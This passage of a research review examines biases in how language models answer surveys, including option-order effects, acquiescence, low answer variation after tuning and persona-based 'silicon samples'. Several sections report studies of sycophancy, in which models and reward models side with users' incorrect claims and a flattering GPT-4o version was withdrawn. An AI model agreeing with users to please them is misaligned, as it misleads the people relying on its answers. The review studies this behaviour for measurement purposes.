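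In one example, a compressed version of the smaller model had to pick the items that would be most useful in a power failure. It chose option A in all four orders, so it was right only once. But its average probability for the right answer (flashlights and batteries) was 38%, compared with 24% for the next most likely option.

Khan and colleagues separately report how often answers change with the order of the options and how unevenly answers are spread across positions. Survey studies would need both figures to distinguish a fixed habit of favoring certain positions from firm answers that change with the order.

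### Whose opinions do models reflect?

If a model's answers are nearly even, it will appear to represent whichever people happen to give nearly even answers. This matters for a well-known study by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, which compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with 60 groups of Americans. They used 1,498 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center and defined alignment on each question as

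$$\text{alignment} = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

where $N$ is the number of options. $W$, the Wasserstein distance, measures how much probability has to move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. An alignment of 1 is a perfect match. The researchers then averaged over all questions.

They found that base models' views were closest to those of moderates, Protestants, Catholics and people on lower incomes, and that all the models represented widowed people and people aged 65 or over poorly. Models trained further on human feedback had shifted towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people.

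Evenness can produce such a ranking. Suppose a model gives each of four options 25% on every question. One group of people answers 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%, and another answers 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%. The model's alignment is 0.95 with the first group and 0.65 with the second. The model would seem to share the first group's views even if it had chosen its answers at random.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. In the Pew surveys, moderates, Protestants, Catholics and people on lower incomes spread their answers across the options most evenly within their demographic categories, while people aged 65 or over and widowed people did so least evenly. Models' alignment with a group rose with the entropy of the group's answers. This also held in the census and in international surveys with about 2,300 questions and 60 national populations, before and after averaging over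 orders. They conclude that these alignment scores reflect the groups more than the models.

Santurkar and colleagues had checked that their results held when they changed the order of the options. But this doesn't answer the objection, because an even distribution looks the same in any order.

The reinterpretation is more convincing for base models than for tuned ones. Evenness alone would lead every model to rank the groups in the same order, but two OpenAI models ranked them differently. The small base model ada was most aligned with moderates (0.822, compared with 0.791 for the very liberal), while the tuned model text-davinci-003 was most aligned with liberals (0.721, compared with 0.661 for the very conservative). Santurkar and colleagues also report that text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating of more than 99%, which is far from an even split.

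Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the liberal shift could come from order and label bias. Before averaging, Llama 2 70B Chat and two tuned Llama 3 models were exceptions to the link between alignment and evenness. They report that after averaging, the link held for every model they considered. But they left OpenAI's models out of the opinion surveys because of the cost and didn't test AI21's at all, so they didn't retest any of the nine original models on the disputed questions.

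### Agreement needs its own correction

Averaging over option orders cancels preferences for a position or a letter, but not acquiescence or a preference for "no", which *RBCorr* (2026) found to a moderate degree in every model it covers. To remove both kinds of bias, a researcher would need to ask each question in opposite wordings, with several option orders for each wording.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues weren't testing for acquiescence, and most of their census questions ask for facts about a person. Their results can't rule out acquiescence either. A model with the usual human gap of 10 points between opposite wordings, and no other preference, would say "yes" 55% of the time. The entropy of that answer is 0.99, where 1 is a perfectly even split.

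The nearest counterpart for agreement bias comes from Meyer and colleagues, who found that models' trait estimates cluster near the midpoint of the scale once the bias is separated out. But a midpoint estimate doesn't show that the answers are evenly distributed. A model that answers 3 to every item and a model that chooses all five numbers equally often both have a trait estimate of 3, but the first has an entropy of 0 and the second an entropy of 1. Judging whether a model's answers carry any information about its views therefore requires looking at their spread as well as their average.

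### Newer models often vary too little

The census study covers models from 2024 and earlier, and its clearest result is about base models. People mostly use instruction-tuned models, which recent research finds have nearly the opposite problem when they answer the same prompt repeatedly.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, had GPT-4o answer Pew questions as invented people described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. They ran each combination of persona and question 50 times at a temperature of 1. In 57 of 100 combinations, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time. The entropy of the answers averaged only 9% of the maximum.

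Repeating most answers isn't necessarily a mistake, because a real person would do the same. But a persona's six attributes describe a whole group of people, who disagree with each other. To match Pew's results, about 46% of the probability in the pooled answers of 100 personas would have had to move to another option. Making the personas match the actual respondents' attributes didn't help.

Instruction tuning appears to make this worse. Jang and colleagues asked models to produce answers in specified proportions, such as 70% of one option and 30% of another, and measured how much probability the models misplaced. Averaged over five targets, the error rose from 0.19 in the base version to 0.34 in the tuned version for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen 2.5. For OLMo 2, whose developers released every stage of training, the error grew with each stage,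 from 0.24 to 0.44. Training Qwen further on code, without instructions, didn't have this effect.

Other studies report similar results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) found that tuning made three models more confident in their answers but not much more accurate. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) reports that most models' probabilities for "yes" and "no" are close to 0 or 1.

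The evidence on leading models is less direct. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and two other models for a random number from 1 to 100, each favoured one number. This suggests that newer models also concentrate on one answer, but picking a number isn't the same as answering an opinion question.

A model can answer firmly every time and still change its answer with the format, so low variation within one prompt is compatible with high entropy after averaging. In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) gave the tuned model Qwen3-4B-Instruct 18 pairs of questions, each pair in both orders. On 17 of the pairs, the model put more than 99% of the probability on one option in over half the measurements. For the 13 pairs with lettered options, Kang also swapped which option was A and which was B.

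Kang measured how much the probability that a model answers two questions differently depends on which question comes first. In human surveys, the order hardly changes this probability. For one pair of questions from a 1997 survey, the probability changed by −0.56 with one assignment of letters to the answer options and by +0.92 with the other. The average, +0.18, looks like a modest order effect, even though the model responded strongly to the order in both cases, in opposite directions. Swapping the letters changed the outcome of Kang's main test on 4 of the 13 pairs. The study is a pilot with one small model, but it shows how an average can hide firm answers.

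Varying the format can still restore some useful variation. Jang and colleagues randomly changed the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. They report that the entropy for a single persona and question rose from 9% to about 35% of the maximum, and that the distance from Pew's results fell from 0.46 to 0.36.

When a model nearly always gives the same answer, almost any added variation could reduce this distance, so the researchers checked whether the new variation made sense. Differences between Democratic and Republican personas became more like the real ones, and the correlation across questions rose from 0.57 to 0.68. For two open models, the pooled answers were also closer to the model's own estimate of how the population would answer than to an even split. So averaging over formats doesn't always produce a flat distribution.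 But the researchers changed three things at once, and their models were playing people with known backgrounds, whereas the models in the census study had no such information.

Order effects still vary widely in size. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved the average answers of a small tuned model, Phi-3-mini, by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. But *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes a larger model that chose the first of three positions 31.8% of the time and the other two 34.1% and 34.2%. *RBCorr* reports that larger and instruction-tuned versions usually have less label bias than smaller and base ones. In the census study, however, tuning barely affected A-bias.

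Training can also make a model less sensitive to order. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) describes a version of Llama 3 8B trained on the distributions of people's survey answers. Shuffling the options lowered its scores by only 0.02 to 0.08, from values between 0.78 and 0.89. Researchers who use a company's model through its interface usually can't train it this way. For these models, *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values, recommends changing the order of the options, since telling a model that the order is random doesn't eliminate the bias.

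### Do token probabilities match written answers?

The census study used only the probabilities of the answer letters and never asked the models to write an answer. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, it had to add the instruction "Please respond with a single letter." Without it, on most questions, no answer letter was among the five most probable tokens, the only ones OpenAI's interface showed.

Small open models often put much of their probability on tokens other than the answer letters. In Khan and colleagues' tests, the four answer letters together got 79% of the probability in the smaller Qwen model and 73% in the larger one.

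Xinpeng Wang and colleagues found in 2024 that a model's most probable first token often doesn't match its written answer to a survey question. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) cites this finding and compares eight ways of getting an answer, using 10 open models and about 32 million simulated responses. The models had to predict how real people in the United States and Germany had answered political questions.

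Each question came in four formats, with the options as words or letters and in the original or reversed order. The table shows how well a model's answers agreed across these formats, measured by Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Method | 1–3 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the first token | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
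| The same, but only valid options can appear | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Model must write one of the options | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Model answers freely, then classifies its own reply | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

In the larger models, written answers were much more consistent than answers from token probabilities. Ahnert and colleagues suggest that biases such as A-bias explain the poor agreement of the token methods, and they recommend against using these methods. The first row may even be too favourable, because the table leaves out cases with more than 10% invalid answers, which were more common with token methods.

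Requiring the model to write one of the options also made its predictions of individual votes clearly more accurate in the three election surveys. On the Pew questions about social change, the improvement was too small to be significant. Different formats may also be unusually likely to agree on elections. If the prompt says that someone is a strong Democrat, a Democratic vote is a sensible prediction in every format. Without such clues, the model's written answers might depend more on the order of the options.

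Token probabilities and written answers sometimes agree. Kang drew 200 samples for each of several combinations of question pair and order, and the results were consistent with the token probabilities. In those prompts, the model had to choose between two labels, and all other tokens together had a probability of at most about 2 in 10 million. Token probabilities are therefore a reasonable substitute for written answers when the labels have nearly all the probability, which a researcher can check before rescaling the label probabilities.

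Jang and colleagues found too little variation in GPT-4o's written answers, so their result doesn't depend on the choice of method. The near-even answers in the census study do depend on it, and written answers to the same 25 questions might look quite different, particularly for tuned models.

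## Is agreeing with a questionnaire the same as agreeing with a user?

Sycophancy is agreeing too easily with a person, as when a chatbot praises a user's hopeless business plan. A model that agrees with both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet" on a questionnaire also agrees too easily, but there may be no person for it to agree with, so the two behaviors may not share a cause.

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues measured sycophancy using test questions written by language models. A year later, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported it in five leading AI assistants and attributed it to human raters who favour answers that agree with the user. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that Google's PaLM models followed users' opinions more as they got larger and after instruction tuning. The models also agreed with incorrect sums when the user did, although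 they otherwise identified those sums as wrong.

Agreeing with a user isn't always a fault, since users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement, where the model should have corrected, qualified or resisted the user's claim. Measuring acquiescence doesn't require this distinction, because agreeing with both a statement and its opposite is a mistake whichever is true.

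### How to tell them apart

Sycophancy should change with the opinion of the user. Acquiescence should appear for a statement and its opposite even if no user has given an opinion. Label and position bias should follow the printed options instead. We can add all of this to the earlier equation for an answer:

$$x = m + k(\theta - m) + b + su + \ell q + \varepsilon$$

Here $u$ is +1 if the user supports the statement, −1 if the user rejects it and 0 if the user has given no opinion. $s$ is how strongly the model sides with the user. The last new term accounts for the order of the options, where $q$ is +1 if "agree" comes first and −1 if it comes last, and $\ell$ is the preference for the first option. With these effects in separate terms, $b$ represents only the preference for agreeing.

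The average answer over both statements and both orders of the options is $m + b$ when the user states no opinion, $m + b + s$ when the user supports whichever statement the model is given, and $m + b - s$ when the user rejects it. So $s$ is half the difference between the last two averages.

If every user in a test supports the statement, the researcher measures only the sum $b + s$. *SyPS* (2026) compares sycophancy scores under different prompts, and its score on one of three datasets is the rate of "agree" answers. A model that agreed with everything would get the highest possible score. *SyPS* also reports the change in score from a neutral prompt, and this difference removes $b$ as long as $b$ is the same under both prompts.

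An experiment could separate all three tendencies by crossing them. This table shows what a model with only one of them, and no view of its own about pets, would answer:

| Situation | Acquiescence | Sycophancy | Preference for the first option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion given; "Cats make better pets than dogs" | agree | no lean | agree |
| No opinion given; "Dogs make better pets than cats" | agree | no lean | agree |
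| User prefers cats; "Cats make better pets than dogs" | agree | agree | agree |
| User prefers cats; "Dogs make better pets than cats" | agree | disagree | agree |
| Any of these with "disagree" printed first | unchanged | unchanged | disagree |

The fourth row is the most informative because acquiescence and sycophancy predict opposite answers there. The experiment should also include a neighbour who prefers cats or dogs. A model that agrees with the neighbour as readily as with the user is following any opinion in the prompt, which isn't quite sycophancy. With two statements, five situations (no opinion, user for cats, user for dogs, neighbour for cats, neighbour for dogs) and two orders, each topic needs only 20 prompts.

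### Stating an opinion or asking a question

Someone who writes "Cats make better pets than dogs" has told the model what they think. The question "Do cats make better pets than dogs?" raises the same idea without giving an opinion, so $u$ falls from +1 to roughly 0. If the model agrees less with the idea when asked the question, acquiescence can't be the reason unless $b$ also differs between statements and questions.

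*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested sycophancy in controlled experiments, defining it as favouring answers that affirm the user over critical engagement. Models were substantially more sycophantic when users made statements than when they asked questions. Sycophancy rose steadily with the certainty the user expressed, and it was stronger when the opinion was in the first person ("I believe") than when the prompt attributed it to "the user". The researchers also varied whether the opinion affirmed or denied something, which helps separate sycophancy from a preference for "yes".

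Having the model turn a statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more reliably than telling it not to be sycophantic. This makes sense if the stated opinion causes the agreement, because the question no longer includes that opinion.

The effect of user commitment may differ between models. *SWAY* (2026) compared yes-or-no answers to debate questions at three levels of user commitment. Most of the significant changes went in the same direction, but Gemma and Claude Sonnet each had a significant change in the opposite direction with one of the phrasings.

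These findings are slightly worrying for questionnaires. Most items are statements rather than questions, and personality items are in the first person. A model might take "I like to go to parties" as the user talking about themselves and agree out of sycophancy. Questions with item-specific options, such as how often someone goes to parties, would remove both the apparent opinion and the option to agree.

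### What "right?" does to an answer

People often ask a chatbot to confirm a choice by adding a tag, as in "Luna is the better choice, right?" *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested the effect of such tags. The first version, from July 2026, covered 45 models. The October version covers 106, from more than 20 companies and about four years of releases.

Parikh wrote 20 decisions with no correct answer. Half are matters of taste, such as naming a cat Luna or Willow, and half are bigger choices, such as buying or renting a home. The models could answer only "yes" or "no". Parikh asked about both options of each decision and averaged the results, so a model's own preference for Luna cancels out, and so does a constant preference for "yes" when he compares two phrasings. The table shows how often the models said "yes", on average:

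| Wording of the question | Neutral question | "…, right?" | "…, maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?", with only Luna named | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, with both names given | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

With all three wordings, nearly every model agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?". Ambiguity explains part of this gap, since "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" can mean that Luna might be better, and a model can say "yes" to that for both names without contradicting itself. "I should go with Luna, maybe?" is harder to read that way. Its gap was smaller, at 20.6 points compared with 27.3, but 103 of 106 models still agreed more with "maybe?".

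Whether adding "right?" raises or lowers agreement depends on the model's age. With only one name given, the tag made GPT-3.5 Turbo say "yes" 4 points more often and GPT-6.1 Sol 28 points less often. It raised agreement by 7 points in Claude 3 Haiku and lowered it by 39 points in Claude Sonnet 5.5. In five of the six model families Parikh compared, the effect went from roughly zero or positive in older models to negative in newer ones. DeepSeek was the exception.

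The trend also depends on the neutral question. When Parikh asked "Should I go with Luna?", models of every generation agreed less with the tag, significantly in 81 cases. When the question gave both names, 14 models agreed significantly less with the tag and 12 significantly more. These are mostly the same models, so one wording isn't enough to call any of them sycophantic or resistant. Braun's yes-or-no results similarly depended on how often the models chose option A in the neutral form.

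Some of the older models' apparent sycophancy was a preference for the word "yes". Parikh repeated the test with the letters A and B instead of "yes" and "no", using each letter for "yes" equally often. The tag effect fell from +32 to +4 points for MythoMax, from +24 to +6 for Phi-4 and from +16 to 0 for Qwen 2.5 72B. A constant preference for "yes" would already have cancelled out, so in these models the preference must have been stronger when the tag was present. The newer models' resistance persisted with letters. Of 49 models whose tag effect was clearly negative with "yes" and "no", 48 still had a negative effect.

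Newer models seem to react to the form of the user's sentence and not to the user's wish for approval, so they haven't necessarily learned to resist pressure from users. When the user stated the same preference without a tag like "right?", as in "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. One GPT-5.6 model agreed 28 points less with "right?" and 48 points more with "I've settled on". Other tags worked like "right?", and the effects of "correct?" and "right?" had a correlation of 0.89 across models.

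This also helps reconcile Parikh's results with those of Dubois and colleagues. A firmly stated preference raised agreement in both studies. The exception is the tag question, which is part statement and part question.

In Parikh's test, a lower rate of "yes" doesn't always mean disagreement, because about half of the longer replies beginning with "no" that a human coder checked were refusals or amounted to "it depends". Some of the 24 points may also be appropriate agreement in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' sense, since if someone has already settled on a cat's name, that is a reason to think it's the better choice for them. Parikh also never had the user prefer one option and ask about the other ("I've settled on Willow. Is Luna the better choice?"), the combination that best separates sycophancy from acquiescence.

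### Where agreement with users comes from

Companies commonly train their models on people's judgements of which answer is better, and this training may reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

Yet the preference for agreement is weak in the data that developers train on. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers were in three public datasets where people chose between answers. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers, and only 1.5 points in Community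 Alignment, which sampled people from five countries.

Raters often preferred agreeable answers when the user was right, and rewarding those answers does no harm in itself. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Models trained on different collections could therefore learn quite different behaviour.

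Developers often train a chatbot on scores from a reward model, a separate program that predicts which answer people would prefer, rather than directly on human choices. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions that each could answer correctly. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models preferred that answer 24% to 63% of the time. The researchers tried to remove this bias by deleting the direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to agreeing with the user. They couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

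Language models can also do the grading, following written instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write instructions that reward values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but those for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. They trained a small Llama model with the instructions for each value, and again with instructions that rewarded the opposite. The rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.9% when training rewarded the values and 36.9% when it rewarded their opposites. With 20 randomly picked values, rewarding the value raised the rate for some and lowered it for others.

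Parikh followed four openly published models through their training. In each, the effect of a user saying "I've settled on Luna" on the model's agreement grew by 14 to 22 points from the base version to the final one. But two of the base models already agreed 17 and 19 points more when the user had settled on an option. Some agreement with users therefore seems to come from learning to predict text, before any training that rewards agreement.

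Agreement can rise without any training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages written to elicit inappropriate agreement, each tailored to an invented user. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that user before the message raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7.0 points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. Sycophancy predicts this pattern but acquiescence doesn't, because the message stayed the same and only the information about the user changed.

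### Does sycophancy explain the bias on questionnaires?

Meyer and colleagues argue that agreement bias on questionnaires doesn't come from training that rewards models for agreeing. If it did, they reason, all of the models should lean towards agreement, but some lean the other way. They suggest treating the bias as potentially a separate phenomenon, not as a by-product of the training that follows text prediction. Their argument relies on three premises of unequal strength.

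One premise is that some models are biased toward agreeing and others toward disagreeing, which depends on where zero is. If the items are hard to agree with, every $\hat b$ is too low by the same amount, and a group of models that all acquiesce could be spread around zero. People's estimates on the same items cluster near zero, which suggests that the zero point is not far off, although people's own acquiescence could hide a small error. Parikh's neutral questions also point to large differences between models. A consistent respondent who had to name the better option would say "yes" half the time, but with only one name given, the models' "yes" rates ranged from 1% to 91%. Since some "no" answers are refusals, the low rates are weaker evidence of a bias than the high ones.

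Another premise is that training would push every model the same way. Even if it did, models could end up on both sides of zero because they start with different biases. For example, if three base models have biases of −0.6, −0.1 and +0.3, and training adds 0.2 to each, the results are −0.4, +0.1 and +0.5. Detecting the push requires comparing the same models before and after training, and Meyer and colleagues tested no base models. Bhatt and Ivanova did make this comparison on yes-or-no questions, and the tuned versions were less biased on average, whichever answer they favoured. This is evidence against a uniform push towards "yes", and it supports Meyer and colleagues' conclusion better than the two-sided bias does.

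Training could also push models in different directions. All five of Fein and colleagues' reward models favoured some answer positions over others, but not all favoured the same ones. The oldest strongly favoured the last option. Chatbots trained with different reward models might pick up different preferences, although Fein and colleagues didn't test this. Developers may also train against sycophancy. Parikh notes that OpenAI added a reward signal aimed at sycophancy after withdrawing an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. The two-sided bias is therefore evidence against a shared push towards agreement, but it doesn't rule out training as the cause.

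The remaining premise is that a sycophantic model would agree with questionnaire items. In Meyer and colleagues' study, a system message told each model to act as a respondent and to output only a valid answer. The model then accepts or rejects "I keep my cool" as a description of itself. The user hasn't given an opinion, so $u$ is 0 and we would expect no lean in either direction from sycophancy. A model that disagrees with everything therefore isn't evidence against sycophancy.

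If models read the items as the user's opinions, the argument is stronger, but only for models that lean towards disagreement. Models that lean towards agreement could still be partly sycophantic. A researcher could test this by comparing a model's answers when the prompt says that the user holds the view in the item, that the user rejects it, or that a test publisher wrote it and nobody in the conversation has a view. Meyer and colleagues didn't make this comparison.

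Parikh's results suggest more directly that the two tendencies are separate. How often a model said "yes" to the neutral question barely predicted how adding "right?" changed its answers, with correlations between -0.2 and 0.2 for each wording. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and a recent Mistral Small model said "yes" to the neutral question almost equally often, at 85% and 84%. Adding "right?" lowered Gemini's rate by 22 points and raised Mistral's by 12.

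Models also agreed with users more uniformly than they agreed with questionnaires. Once the user had settled on an option, almost every model moved towards agreement. With no stated preference, some models said "yes" to nearly everything and others to almost nothing. If the bias on questionnaires were mainly sycophancy, we would expect most models to lean towards "yes" there too. Meyer and colleagues are therefore probably right that sycophancy isn't the main cause on personality tests. The case is weaker for opinion surveys, because a user might well believe a statement such as "Abortion should be a legal option".

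### Do agreeable characters agree more with users?

Even if acquiescence and sycophancy are separate, a personality test could predict sycophancy through agreeableness, a trait that includes trusting others and avoiding conflict. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested this with 13 small open models, each playing 275 characters. The characters included a monk who prays for the suffering and an investor who buys struggling factories to strip their assets.

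Such a study can easily find a connection that isn't there. Suppose the characters' acquiescence $b$ varies independently of both their agreeableness $\theta$ and their sycophancy $s$, which are also unrelated to each other. With a share $p$ of reverse-keyed items, the agreeableness score is $\theta + b(1-2p)$. If every user in the sycophancy test supports the opinion in question, the score on that test rises with $s + b$. The covariance of the two scores is then

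$$(1-2p)\,\sigma_b^2$$

On a scale with only forward-keyed items, characters who agree with everything would seem both agreeable and sycophantic, so the two scores would correlate even though agreeableness and sycophancy are unrelated. On a balanced scale, where half the items are reverse-keyed, $p$ is 0.5 and the covariance is zero.

Shah and colleagues report using a balanced scale, with five forward-keyed and five reverse-keyed items for each of trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. Their results are consistent with a balanced scale. When playing the characters, Qwen 3 0.6B agreed with 100% of users' opinions, yet its average agreeableness score was only 0.54 on a range from 0 to 1. If it also agreed with most questionnaire items, a scale with only forward-keyed items would have given it a score near 1.

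In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed significantly more with users. Because the questionnaire's scale was balanced, acquiescence can't easily explain these correlations. The highest correlation was 0.87, for Llama 3.1 8B, but the difference in behaviour was small. With a score of 1 meaning that the model always agrees with the user, the more agreeable half of its characters averaged 0.09 and the less agreeable half 0.01. Without a character, the same model scored 0.36, so playing even an agreeable character usually made it agree less. The abstract gives an effect size of 2.33 standard deviations, but the largest in the results is 1.28.

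The sycophancy test was unbalanced because each prompt asked for agreement with a user's opinion, typically with "Don't you agree?", and the researchers didn't test the opposite opinion. The score therefore mixes sycophancy with acquiescence and with what the character would think anyway. For example, one user says that schools should abolish grades because they cause stress and unhealthy competition. A gentle therapist might agree with this more than an asset-stripping investor would, without any wish to please. Adding prompts in which users defend grades would show whether the therapist agrees with them too.

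Comparisons between models can also mislead, even on a balanced scale. Across the 13 models, average agreeableness and average sycophancy have a correlation of about 0.7, calculated from the published averages. This comes largely from Qwen 3 0.6B, Gemma 3 1B and Yi 6B, which agreed with users most and also had the highest agreeableness scores, between 0.54 and 0.59. But these scores are close to the midpoint, where strong acquiescence would put them on a balanced scale. They look high only because the other models rated the same characters lower, at 0.40 to 0.46 on average. The three models also hardly distinguished between characters, with standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.09, compared with 0.16 to 0.24 in nine of the other ten models. These three may simply agree with almost anything, so the correlation doesn't show that agreeableness makes a model sycophantic.

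## Do models that play human respondents acquiesce as people do?

A silicon sample is a set of personas, played by a model, that replaces or supplements human survey respondents. Researchers who want to know what people think would prefer no acquiescence in either kind of sample. But researchers who want to predict a survey's results, or test a questionnaire before paying for human respondents, need simulated respondents with the same biases as people. If the simulated respondents never acquiesce, the test won't reveal that the questionnaire gives misleading scores to people who do.

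People differ in how much they acquiesce, so a simulation has to get three things right about the bias $b$:

- its average, so that simulated people lean towards agreement as much as real people do overall
- its spread, because some people agree much more readily than others
- its links with characteristics such as education or age, so that the right people acquiesce

A model that gave every simulated person a bias of exactly 0.2 might match the human average and still fail on spread and links.

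Common ways of checking silicon samples can't show whether the simulated respondents acquiesce as people do. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) describes two of them, comparing each simulated answer with the real person's answer and comparing the distributions of simulated and real answers. Both check one question at a time, but separating acquiescence from opinion requires answers to opposite statements. Tjuatja and colleagues concluded in 2023 that models generally don't share people's response biases, so researchers can't assume a match.

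### 37 models as Lithuanian employees

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, compared acquiescence in simulated respondents with acquiescence in the people they were based on. Those people were 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 items in March and April 2020 about their performance, engagement with work and attitudes to change in their organisation.

Each of 37 models, released between late 2024 and mid-2026, played the same 100 of these employees. The prompt gave 11 facts about the person, including gender, age, education, whether they were a manager, and how relevant recent changes at work were to them, but none of their answers. The model answered all 68 items in one request, in Lithuanian, with instructions to use the full scale and not to adjust its answers to look good.

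To measure acquiescence, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used the two scales that have both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. One has 18 items on attitudes to change, five reverse-keyed, and the other has 15 items on engagement with change, eight reverse-keyed. They averaged the raw answers to the two kinds of item so that attitudes to change cancel out, as in the formula for $\hat b$. They then subtracted the human average and divided by the standard deviation between people. A model that scores 0 therefore acquiesces as much as these employees do on average, rather than not at all.

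| Developer | Acquiescence compared with people, in human standard deviations |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 +0.89; GPT-5.5 +0.69; GPT-5.4 nano +0.69; GPT-5.4 mini +0.21; GPT-OSS 120B +0.07 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 −0.13; Opus 4.7 −0.19; Haiku 4.5 −0.28; Sonnet 4.6 −0.35; Opus 4.8 −0.36; Sonnet 5 −0.54 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash +0.91; Gemma 4 31B +0.49; Gemini 3.5 Flash +0.44; Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.24; Gemini 3.1 Pro +0.09; Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite −0.03 |
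| xAI | Grok 4.20 reasoning +0.54; Grok 4.1 fast +0.42; Grok 4.1 fast reasoning +0.34; Grok 4.20 +0.31; Grok 4.3 +0.27 |
| MiniMax | M2.7 +0.80; M3 −0.28 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.7 Code +0.48; Kimi K2.6 +0.32 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 397B +0.36; Qwen 3.7 Plus +0.30 |
| Zhipu | GLM 5.1 +0.26; GLM 5.2 +0.07 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick +0.24; Llama 4 Scout +0.04 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek 3.2 +0.14; V4 Pro +0.11 |
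| Others | Amazon Nova 2 Lite +1.26; Mistral Large 3 +0.10; Nvidia Nemotron 3 Super +0.07 |

The average is +0.24, and 29 of the 37 models acquiesced more than people. If people's acquiescence follows a bell curve, a model at +0.24 acquiesces more than about 60% of people, and Nova 2 Lite, at +1.26, more than about 90%. All six Claude models acquiesced less than people, as did only two of the other 31, so the direction of the error could depend on which developer's model is used. Values within about 0.1 of zero could easily be due to chance, because the human average comes from 263 people and has a standard error of about 0.06.

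For many models the average is therefore roughly right, a better result than Meyer and colleagues' study of personality tests might suggest. But the two studies differ in more than the personas. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's models could see all the items and their own earlier answers, which can hide acquiescence. With five models, the researchers also split the questionnaire into several requests, which changed the scores considerably, but they didn't report the effect on acquiescence. The index also can't distinguish agreement from a preference for high numbers.

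Personas don't guarantee a lean towards agreement, either. Lu and colleagues' models also answered as survey respondents with given backgrounds, and they favoured "no".

### What else didn't match

The models chose the endpoints of the answer scale less often than people did (about 5% of answers, compared with 27%) and the midpoint more often (about 38%, compared with 21%). This makes the acquiescence figures harder to interpret, because halving every answer's distance from the midpoint also halves the measured bias. A model that tends strongly to agree but avoids the endpoints could therefore score close to the human average.

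Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tried two remedies on six models. In one, they told the model to use the whole scale, to vary as a real person would and not to be too agreeable. In the other, they showed it the complete answers of three real employees.

| | Acquiescence compared with people | Endpoint answers | Midpoint answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 27% | 21% |
| Models, usual prompt | +0.21 | 4% | 37% |
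| With the instruction | +0.33 | 10% | 32% |
| With three people's answers | +0.18 | 4% | 38% |

Telling the models not to be too agreeable didn't reduce their acquiescence and may have slightly increased it. The instruction did bring their use of the scale somewhat closer to people's, while the examples changed almost nothing.

The simulated answers were also more consistent across items than people's answers, with a higher Cronbach's alpha in 79% of the comparisons. The models' narrower range of answers, which Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė give as the reason, isn't enough to explain this, because halving every answer's distance from the midpoint leaves the correlations between items, and therefore alpha, unchanged. A program trained to tell real employees from simulated ones was nearly always right, whichever model produced the simulated answers.

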